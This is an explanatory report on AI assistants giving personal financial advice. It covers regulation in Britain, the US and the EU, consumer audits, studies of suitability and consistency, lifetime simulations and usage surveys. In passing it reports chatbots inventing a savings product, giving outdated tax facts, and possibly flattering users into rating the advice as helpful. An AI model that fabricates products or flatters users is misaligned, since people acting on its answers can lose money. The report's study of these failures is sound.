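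OpenAI's fraud investigators look for criminal users, so they wouldn't catch ChatGPT giving an honest user bad advice.

### Why bad financial advice is harder to detect

Suicide classifiers detect signs of danger in what users write, but the man with the inheritance writes nothing alarming. A classifier could easily detect that he is asking about money, but 200 million other people also ask about money each month, most of them with no emergency. If all of them saw a banner telling them to see an adviser, they would soon ignore it.

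The detector would therefore have to assess the answer, and a correct answer can become wrong when the rules change. Britain's tax year begins on 6 April, so advice given on 5 April about this year's allowance may be out of date the next day. Developers would need to keep a dated record of the rules for every country they serve. They would also need to know where the user lives and which year the question concerns.

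Checking the facts still wouldn't show whether the advice suits the person. A reviewer who read the man's conversation might approve a recommendation to buy a share fund because he never mentioned his job. Data from linked accounts could help a detector as well as the assistant, but only if the developer used it to check answers, and many users might object to staff reading their bank records.

Detectors of bad financial advice are hard to improve because outcomes are delayed. Developers can ask financial planners to label an answer soon after it is given, just as they can ask clinicians to label a conversation about suicide, but the loss that would confirm a planner's judgement may come years later.

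Some failures are much easier to catch. Software could have found the error by comparing the limits in OpenAI's savings plan with the spending. It could also check whether an assistant had asked about debt before recommending an investment. Scams in progress may resemble a crisis. If a user says that someone from the bank has told them to move their savings to a "safe account", the assistant has good reason to interrupt.

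### When a reply legally counts as advice

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides whether a business needs authorisation by looking at what it does, not what technology it uses. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options without making such a recommendation. A business needs authorisation only if it also carries on the activity commercially and continuously, which is known as the "by way of business" test.

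A regulated adviser must find out enough about the client to give suitable advice. If the man lost money in a risky fund that an adviser recommended without asking about his job, he could complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If the firm had failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) might pay. Neither covers ordinary investment losses after suitable advice.

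In the FCA's view, set out in its March 2026 perimeter report, people who use general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT and Claude aren't receiving regulated advice and have neither protection. It reasons that these assistants aren't set up to help people make financial decisions. A language model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter.

ChatGPT's personal finance feature makes that distinction harder to maintain. ChatGPT as a whole is still a general tool, but the feature has its own financial dashboard, memory and benchmark. OpenAI had launched it only in the United States, so the FCA hadn't had to classify it. If OpenAI brought it to Britain, the regulator would have to decide whether to assess the whole assistant or just the feature.

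Many people assume they are protected when they use AI for financial advice. In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers in April, only 40% correctly said they would have no formal recourse after advice from a general-purpose tool, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

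#### The United States

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for payment. The Act exempts genuine publishers, and the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) because they didn't give personal advice.

It is unclear whether the Act covers AI assistants. People pay for ChatGPT, and an answer based on someone's age and savings is more personal than a newsletter. But OpenAI sells a tool for any task and could argue that it isn't in the business of advising on securities. Either way, the Act wouldn't cover much of what people ask, since paying off a credit card or choosing when to claim a state pension doesn't involve securities.

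Registered advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this duty and also requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. Those rules therefore cover a broker's chatbot, but FINRA has no authority over companies that aren't members, such as OpenAI. Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have ruled on whether a general-purpose assistant counts as an adviser.

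Consumer protection law may give Americans another route. Eight states are suing OpenAI over its safety claims, and their complaints also mention poor tax advice. The states don't need to show that ChatGPT is a financial adviser.

#### The European Union

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about transactions in financial instruments. Authorised firms must check that their advice is suitable. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in May 2024 that firms using AI must still follow these rules and act in their clients' best interests. In 2025 it warned retail investors against relying on AI tools alone.

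As in Britain, this leaves a gap when people ask a model directly for financial advice. A bank in Paris is responsible for what its chatbot recommends, but if a customer gets the same answer from ChatGPT, it is much less clear that anyone has provided a regulated service.

### The Mills Review

The most detailed official examination of this gap comes from Britain, where the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His team received 140 written submissions and commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, concluded that the rules were broadly sound but that general-purpose assistants were putting pressure on the regulatory perimeter.

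One source of pressure is that assistants can offer more personal support than regulated firms. Since April 2026, British firms have been able to provide "targeted support", meaning recommendations for groups of customers with similar characteristics. A bank could tell the man what might suit people nearing retirement with spare cash, while ChatGPT, which has no authorisation, could tailor its answer to his job, debts and daughter. Firms told the review that the rules restrict them from offering such personal support.

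Mills also worries about how assistants will make money. A developer might charge for a higher tier, accept payment to place a product in an answer, or earn a fee for a referral. Each change could look minor, but together they might turn an assistant into something close to a financial broker before regulators reacted.

His first recommendation was that the FCA review the effects of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm could result, and how the existing rules on advice, promotions and arranging deals apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave both as they are.

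Mills wanted this review finalised within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) gives this as the deadline for launching the review, and parts of the recommendation can be read that way. Mills did not propose extending the perimeter immediately. For the longer term, he suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers over particular activities and direct powers under consumer protection law.

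#### What the FCA has done since

The Treasury would have to propose any change to the regulatory perimeter. In April, ministers and the FCA agreed to work together to understand how AI affects it (HM Treasury, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA over whether platforms like ChatGPT should come within its remit (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*).

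The FCA's clearest public response came in a speech on 19 October, when Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes doesn't report which one the FCA left out. The FCA doesn't appear to have published the review of general-purpose models or confirmed that it has begun.

Rusu also asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about financial information and advice. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports that she acknowledged AI can widen access to financial help while blurring the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity. The FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers.

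Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This doesn't rule out the review or new guidance, and Mills thought guidance could provide early clarity without legislation. But one of his three possible outcomes already looks unlikely, although the FCA hasn't yet published any evidence.

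Disclaimers will help only if they tell people something they don't know. In the FCA's July survey, 73% already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so another notice saying that ChatGPT makes mistakes would add little. Far more people misunderstood their legal protection. A disclaimer saying that users can't take a complaint to the Ombudsman would be more useful than one telling them to consult a professional.

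### Whether to extend the rules

Supporters of wider regulation argue that similar advice should carry similar duties whoever gives it. PIMFA, which represents British wealth managers and financial advisers, wants a "level playing field" for regulated firms, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Its members compete with assistants and would benefit from wider regulation, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. Someone who follows unsuitable advice faces the same loss whether it came from an adviser or from ChatGPT, but only the adviser's client can go to the Ombudsman.

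Some lawyers think the existing rules may already apply. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, argues that the FCA's view deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*). If a court decided that the rules do apply, Parliament wouldn't need to extend the perimeter, but developers would need authorisation for something they already offer to millions of people.

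The main argument against extending the full suitability standard to developers is that most people have no financial adviser. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, expects AI to bring planning support to people who would never pay for advice or be offered it. If developers had to meet the standard, many might stop answering personal questions. The man would then get a general explanation of investment risk, or nothing, and might leave his credit card debt unpaid.

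The legal test could also discourage developers who want to avoid regulation from asking about debts or job security. A reply that takes someone's circumstances into account is more likely to suit them, but it is also more likely to count as regulated advice. OpenAI instead lets users link their accounts, which should make its answers more useful but also increase its legal risk.

Opponents can also point out that nobody has shown how much money people lose through these assistants. Mills wanted the FCA to decide when to intervene based on evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or firms exploiting gaps in the rules. That is reasonable, but evidence of harm will be slow to arrive because regulators often learn about bad advice from complaints, and the Ombudsman can't take complaints about general-purpose assistants. A small number of recorded cases could therefore mean that the advice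 is usually good or that people have nowhere to report bad advice.

The FCA could collect better evidence without requiring full authorisation. It could ask developers for anonymised samples of financial conversations, have qualified advisers grade them, and follow up with users who agree to share what they did next. Rules on paid recommendations could come sooner, because users can't tell from a reply whether someone paid for it. Requiring disclosure also wouldn't stop an assistant from answering questions. Full suitability duties are harder to justify until someone compares the answers people get from assistants with the help they would otherwise get.

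## Tests and simulations of financial advice

Most evidence about the quality of assistants' financial advice comes from outsiders who write or collect their own questions. Some check the answers against current rules and prices. Others change one detail about a client to see whether the recommendation changes, or simulate people who follow an assistant's advice for a lifetime. Their conclusions differ considerably.

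### Two audits by Which?

In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts, including staff from the group's money and legal helplines, marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes giving clear warnings. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, an AI search tool. ChatGPT had the second-lowest score, 64%.

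Each subject area included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The money question, described in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a British account that shelters savings and investments from tax, and the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could lead a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

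People often include wrong figures in their questions, so testing assistants with such a question can expose failures that correctly worded questions would miss. The overall scores were also a poor guide to individual answers. Meta AI noticed the wrong figure despite having the worst score. Perplexity had the best score, but when asked about tax refunds, it and ChatGPT linked to companies known for high fees alongside the free government service.

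Which? ran a second test in 2026, asking the free versions of five tools 15 questions, all about personal finance. It scored each reply out of 20 on each of five criteria. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Tool | Accuracy | Clarity and context | Ethical responsibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 66 | 71 | 60 | 66 |
| Google AI Overviews | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
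| ChatGPT | 58 | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| Perplexity | 58 | 68 | 47 | 60 |

ChatGPT's 58% for accuracy means that its answers averaged 11.6 marks out of 20. As with OpenAI's finance benchmark, these scores aren't error rates. All five tools scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so a neat layout is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

Many of the errors were outdated facts. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to an advice service that no longer exists. It also invented a savings product when asked for the best rates. Other answers described the wrong country. When asked about travel insurance with no mention of Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days at a traveller's medical history. British insurers generally ask about at least the past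 two to five years, so a traveller who relied on that answer might fail to declare a condition.

The tools did better on questions with stable, easy-to-find answers, such as how to pay off debt. They were also fairly good at asking for missing information. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, because one answer dropping from full marks to zero lowers a tool's accuracy score by 6.7 points, and only 9 points separate first from last. It is a weaker defence of individual errors, such as a tax rate almost two years out of date, which are wrong however many other questions the tool answers correctly.

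OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with web search on. But Laughlin notes that search is often off by default in these tools, so a user who doesn't change the settings may get a worse answer. Running the same questions with search on and off would show how much it helps.

Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That figure counts failed answers, while the Which? scores average the marks, so comparing them doesn't show which set of models did better.

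### Which details about a client affect the advice

In April 2026, *One Size Fits None* used 1,000 invented clients to test whether advice was suitable. Each profile included the client's age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and stated willingness to take risk.

In real populations, many of these details are correlated. Older people tend to have more savings, for example, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to age or to wealth. The researchers used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each characteristic across its full range while keeping the characteristics almost uncorrelated. However, it can produce some unlikely clients, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings.

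Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) chose a portfolio for every client from a menu of 20 products. The researchers trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client's details. If it predicts them well, the weight it gives each detail indicates how much that detail affected the advice. The simpler model explained about 88% of the variation in the share of money that GPT-4o put into equities (company shares and share funds). Risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the predictive weight.

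To measure how concentrated the weights are, the researchers square each one and add up the results:

concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Here, *s* is a detail's share of the total weight and *k* is the number of details. The result is 1 if one detail has all the weight, and 0.1 if ten details have equal weight. It was 0.780 for GPT-4o's equity recommendations. Risk tolerance alone contributes 0.882², or 0.778, so the other details, including age, income and debts, add only 0.002.

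The researchers call this "heuristic collapse": a decision that should depend on many factors depends on only one or two. The newer models relied less on risk tolerance, but it was still the most important detail for equities in all of them. The table gives its share of the predictive weight.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
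| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Relying on one detail is sometimes sensible. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important detail was whether the client was saving for someone's education, which carried 72.5% of the weight for GPT-5.4. This makes sense because the menu included a college savings plan that would be useless to most other clients. With equities, though, an adviser who considered only attitude to risk might put too much of the 58-year-old man's $60,000 into shares.

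Web search made portfolios more diversified, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios when they had to search. Two LLM judges preferred most of the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote after searching, because these cited current interest rates and other concrete figures. A client who read only the explanation could easily think the advice had become more personal. The models almost never searched unless the instructions required it.

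Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found that the models could generally give suitable advice. But the profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. A model could respond well to all of these and still ignore a client's income or debts, the fault that *One Size Fits None* found.

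*One Advisor for the Whole World?* put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each in the local language. The models' explanations mentioned local circumstances, but their advice hardly varied by country. They also failed to take into account the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them.

### The same client on two different days

Relying heavily on stated risk tolerance does more damage because people describe it inconsistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from an American survey that asked the same people about their risk tolerance in 2007 and again in 2009. They chose from four answers, ranging from no financial risk to substantial risk, and 41% gave a different answer the second time.

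The researchers drew 800 households from this survey and described each one twice to seven models. They kept the household's age, education, income and wealth at their 2007 values and changed only the answer about risk. Each model recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Average change, all households | Average change if the answer changed | Same prompt asked twice |
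|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models answered quite consistently when the prompt stayed the same (last column), so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the client's answer rather than from randomness in the models.

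#### One client worked through

One client profile in the study describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, a household income of $43,000 and $37,000 in financial assets. This client is willing to take "average financial risks". Suppose the client is asked again and picks the next bolder answer, though nothing else in the profile has changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash moves its recommendation by an average of 28.5 percentage points for each step on the four-answer scale. For this client, that would mean moving

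$37,000 × 0.285 ≈ $10,500

from safer assets into stocks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moves by 19.5 points per step, or about $7,200.

Some movement is reasonable, because the client may have become more willing to take risks. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus random error. If *x* is the client's answer and *m* is the answer that the client's age, income and other facts would predict, the best estimate of the true attitude is

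*m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*), where *λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²).

Here, *ρ* is the reliability of the answer, measured by the correlation between people's first and second answers (0.47). *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain (0.21). So *λ* = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. When the client's answer rises by one step, the adviser should raise its estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a step. Gemini would then move about $3,500 into stocks instead of $10,500.

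This calculation assumes that Gemini wasn't already allowing for unreliable answers. To check, the researchers told the models that answers to this question were very reliable. Gemini and four others barely changed their behaviour, but the two Claude models gave the answer more weight, so they had apparently been discounting it a little. A model could also have ignored this statement, in which case the check wouldn't show whether it had been discounting the answer.

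The calculation also treats every changed answer as an error, even though the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and probably changed some people's attitudes. A second dataset, with no crisis between the answers, covers 171 people in Switzerland and Germany who rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice within six months. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points, and the models' advice again moved by 11 to 18 percentage points on average. If the answers were much more reliable than either dataset suggests, with a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would be moving by about the right amount. The other six models' advice would still be moving 30% to 50% more than it should.

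Advice changed most for younger clients, by an average of 20.4 points for those under 40 compared with 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also limit how much older clients hold in stocks, which leaves less room for the advice to older clients to change.

#### A warning and a question

Bakshi and colleagues tried to make the advice more stable by telling the models that the risk answer was unreliable. This reduced the changes in advice for all seven models, though only slightly for GPT-6.1 Sol. But it also moved the advice for cautious clients towards a generic, moderate allocation. For clients who said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended stock holding rose from 4% to 22%, which is worse advice for anyone who meant that answer.

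Asking clients whether they meant to change an answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, each client's answer moved by one step and the adviser asked about the change. When clients replied that they had misunderstood the question, the average change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. For someone with $37,000, that means moving about $700 instead of about $12,400. When clients confirmed that they had changed their minds, the models still followed the new answer.

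This was close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and an unambiguous reply. Real clients may not know why they answered differently, and an assistant can only ask about a change if it has the earlier answer. Still, a follow-up question takes almost no time, and the mortgage question in the second Which? test shows that assistants can ask for what they need.

### A lifetime of following the advice

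Both of these studies gave the model a complete, tidy profile, which real users rarely do. Choukhmane and colleagues instead used prompts they had collected from American adults, and kept 952 of the 1,000 responses after quality checks. Each person asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22.

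Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulation records the person's age, income, employment and savings.
2. It picks a prompt from a survey respondent in a similar situation and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
3. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for each type of investment.
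5. The simulation draws that year's investment returns, pay changes and possible job loss, which determine where the person starts the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old earns $62,223 after tax, has $24,380 saved and wants to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, regular investment in index funds, and $300 to $600 a month in a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for diversified stock funds and $5,400 for bonds and cash.

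The $5,400 is exactly twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the suggested range for fun, so GPT-5 Mini may have counted money for going out as savings. Errors like this can make a simulation record a recommendation that the user never received. One such error matters little, and the main results were similar when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for dollar amounts directly.

#### Better than what people do now

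GPT-5.2's advice was better than what the respondents said they were doing, by the standards of life cycle theory, the branch of economics that studies how people should spread their spending and risk over a lifetime. The theory generally favours owning a broad mix of stocks, holding fewer of them later in life and keeping emergency savings.

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and respondents overall held an average of about 30% of their savings in stocks. In the simulation, almost everyone owned stocks, and the average share was about 65%, falling after age 45. Nearly all of that money was in diversified funds, with little in single companies or cryptocurrency. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 saved, while almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

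The simulation makes the advice look more effective than it would be in practice. The simulated people follow every recommendation, and the model leaves out credit card debt and buying a home. Anyone who saved a fifth of their income every year would have a healthy balance by 30, regardless of who advised it. A fairer comparison applies the advice once to each respondent's actual finances. The gains are then much smaller but still useful. The share of people who own stocks rises by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average stock holding rises by about 5 points.

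#### Rules of thumb and sharp cuts

The advice was weaker on the details, where GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. In 31% of cases it recommended saving a multiple of 10% of income, and more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings. The 4% rule is popular with financial advisers, but it ignores many differences between retirees. *One Size Fits None* found that models also often gave round numbers. When they couldn't search the web, 89% to 100% of their portfolio percentages were multiples of five.

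The advice was also unusually thrifty. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, which is 1 for someone who values next year's spending as much as this year's and is thought to be slightly below 1 for most people. A discount factor of 1.034 best fitted GPT-5.2's advice, so the advice suits someone who values next year's spending more than this year's. Such advice could be sensible if people usually save less than an adviser tells them to. It could also suit retirees who want to leave money to their children, a motive the economic model doesn't consider.

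The most worrying fault was in the advice to people who had lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by a similar proportion, even when they had plenty of savings. In the economic model, spending hardly falls because people draw on their emergency savings. GPT-5.2's advice included building an emergency fund but gave too little help with using it.

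GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance. If someone has $60 in stocks and $40 in bonds, and the stocks rise by 20%, the portfolio is worth $112 and is 64% stocks. To return to 60%, the investor would sell about $5 of stocks and buy bonds. Instead, it mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing holdings alone, so their exposure to risk drifted with the market. Real households also let their exposure drift, but only about half as much.

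Choukhmane and colleagues fixed some of these faults with a detailed prompt that gave every relevant figure and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning. The discount factor fell to 0.99, and spending dropped less after job loss and recovered sooner, but rebalancing didn't improve. With the ordinary prompts, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed much the same gains and faults as GPT-5.2.

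Repeating the same ordinary prompt five times also produced different advice, with a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the recommended stock share. Bakshi and colleagues found less variation, probably because their models returned a single number, while GPT-5.2 wrote free text that a second model interpreted. Peat (2026) reports in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* that a University of Georgia study also found chatbots' financial advice inconsistent.

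#### Differences between groups

The researchers reran the simulation using prompts from one group of respondents at a time. Income, returns and job losses were identical in each run, so any difference came from the prompts and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

| Whose prompts led to less wealth | Shortfall at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) | Fewer stocks |
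| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) | Fewer stocks |

Less wealth isn't necessarily a worse outcome, because stocks are risky and someone who asks for safe investments should get a more cautious answer. To test whether GPT-5.2 was responding to what women wrote or to their gender, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender.

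In that year, the recommended share of diversified stocks was 1.50 percentage points lower for prompts written by women and labelled female than for prompts written by men and labelled male. Of this gap, 0.96 points came from differences in what women and men wrote, regardless of the label. Women were more likely to mention debt and safe investments, while men more often mentioned stocks. The label alone accounted for the other 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from demand (what people ask) and one-third from supply (how the model answers the same words).

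GPT-5.2's part in this is easier to criticise, because its answers don't disclose that the user's gender affects the advice. The model may be using gender as a rough guide to risk tolerance, or repeating a stereotype from its training data. Labels for race had no detectable effect, but this is only partly reassuring. Developers may have trained the model to ignore explicit statements such as "I am Black" without removing its reactions to names or dialect.

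The split also applies only to recommendations in a single year, and nobody has shown that a third of the $60,000 gap at age 60 would disappear if GPT-5.2 ignored gender.

### Why the tests disagree

A reader could conclude from the Which? tests that assistants are unreliable, from *One Size Fits None* that they only appear to personalise their advice, and from the life cycle simulation that most Americans would be better off following it. All three conclusions can be true because the researchers asked the assistants for different things and compared the answers with different benchmarks.

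These tests can judge the same reply differently. Suppose an assistant tells the man with $60,000 to build an emergency fund and put the rest in a broad stock fund inside a tax-free account. The life cycle simulation would score this advice as an improvement if he now keeps everything in cash. A factual audit might fail the reply because it gives last year's limit for the account. A suitability test would mark it down if the recommendation stayed the same when he mentioned his job and his debt.

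Advice can also be right on average but poor for individuals. If one client should hold 40% in stocks and another 80%, and an assistant recommends 60% to both, its average is right but both clients get the wrong portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did adjust to what people wrote. For example, it recommended saving about 10 percentage points less when a prompt mentioned financial hardship. But their main results concern typical paths over a lifetime, which a model can get right without fitting each person well.

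Whether AI advice seems too risky or too cautious also depends on the comparison group. GPT-5.2's advice looks risky compared with ordinary savers' choices. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most AI advice was more cautious than that of professional advisers. In that study, 190 advisers and nine language models chose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. With the most cautious model setup, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the advisers' average recommendation. The result doesn't apply to AI in general, because some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers and one version of GPT-5.2 nearly matched them.

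However, human advisers typically charge 1% a year, which would reduce the advisers' £230,700 to about £190,300, almost the same as the amount from the most cautious AI's advice. The study included no fee for the AI advice. The advisers answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, so their advice and the models' advice may reflect different market conditions.

Human advisers also make mistakes. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier draft of the same research, found that advisers who held more shares themselves tended to put their real clients into more shares. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) likewise found that advisers' recommendations depended partly on their own characteristics and portfolios. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a language model was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance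 as human advisers were. Human advisers would therefore probably overreact less when a client states a different risk tolerance, but earlier studies found that they often give similar portfolios to quite different clients.

These comparisons with advisers test only which portfolio an adviser picks after reading a written profile, not whether the adviser would have asked about a debt or an insecure job that the client left out.

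## Surveys and experiments on what users do afterwards

Tests of financial advice assess only what an assistant recommends. To learn what people do with the advice, researchers can survey users, or give people advice from a chatbot and record what they choose.

### How many people ask AI about money

Four American surveys from 2026 give very different answers.

| Survey | People asked | What they had done | Share |
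|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 5,075 adults aged 21 or over | Turned to AI for financial advice in the past year | 20% of those who sought any advice |
| NerdWallet | 2,003 adults | Ever used a chatbot for personal finance questions | 26% |
| J.D. Power | 4,000 people | Turned to AI in the past three months to help manage their finances | 40% |
| TD Bank | 2,500 consumers | Asked a language model for financial advice | 55% |

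*20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) describes the Gallup survey, but its headline is wrong because the 20% is a share of adults who had sought financial advice in the past year. If 80% of adults had sought advice, AI users would make up 16% of all adults. Gallup also counted internet research separately, and 73% of advice-seekers chose it, possibly including some who had read an AI summary at the top of a search page.

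The wording of the questions probably explains more of the spread than the length of the period they covered. J.D. Power asked about AI that helps people manage their finances, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* That could include a budgeting app or a bank's automated assistant, while NerdWallet asked only about chatbots. The length of the period doesn't explain the spread, because NerdWallet's question covered any use at all, according to El Issa and Renter in *Data*, yet produced a lower figure than J.D. Power's question about three months.

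TD's figure is the hardest to interpret. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that 55% had asked language models for advice, up from 10% a year earlier. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, describes the same people as using AI to help manage their finances, a broader category. Use has certainly grown, but a change in the question or the sample may explain part of a fivefold rise in one year.

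Survey estimates also depend on how participants are recruited. Gallup used a panel designed to represent the population, while people who volunteer for online surveys may be more likely to use AI. About half of the people Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed had recently used AI for financial advice or information, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Together, the Gallup and NerdWallet results suggest that between a sixth and a quarter of American adults have knowingly asked AI about their money.

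### How many young people ask about their mental health

The best estimate for young people comes from RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In November 2025, RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally, had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional.

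The figure was 13.1% a year earlier. The first questionnaire, reproduced in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025), asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous" and didn't mention stress. Many teenagers feel stressed without feeling any of the other three, so adding stress to the question may account for some of the increase.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Use was more common among those who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so many of these users are already in contact with a doctor who could ask about it. About 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

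Other surveys give higher figures because they cover broader uses. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* cites a finding by Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, but people use companions for entertainment as well as support. In Britain, 37% of adults told pollsters they had used a chatbot to support their "mental health or wellbeing", which could include asking for tips on sleep.

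None of these surveys counts people who turn to a chatbot because they are thinking about suicide. Heo, McBride and colleagues wrote in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (August 2026) that even the share of people who intend to do so is unknown. Their study had only 58 participants, all with significant depression or anxiety.

### People who say the advice cost them money

NerdWallet's survey, carried out by The Harris Poll in June 2026, contains a figure that could easily alarm people: 29% of those who acted on a chatbot's financial advice said that it hurt their finances. The number of people behind it is small. Of the 2,003 adults in the survey, 496 had asked a chatbot about personal finance, and 27% of those had acted on the advice:

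496 × 0.27 ≈ 134 people.

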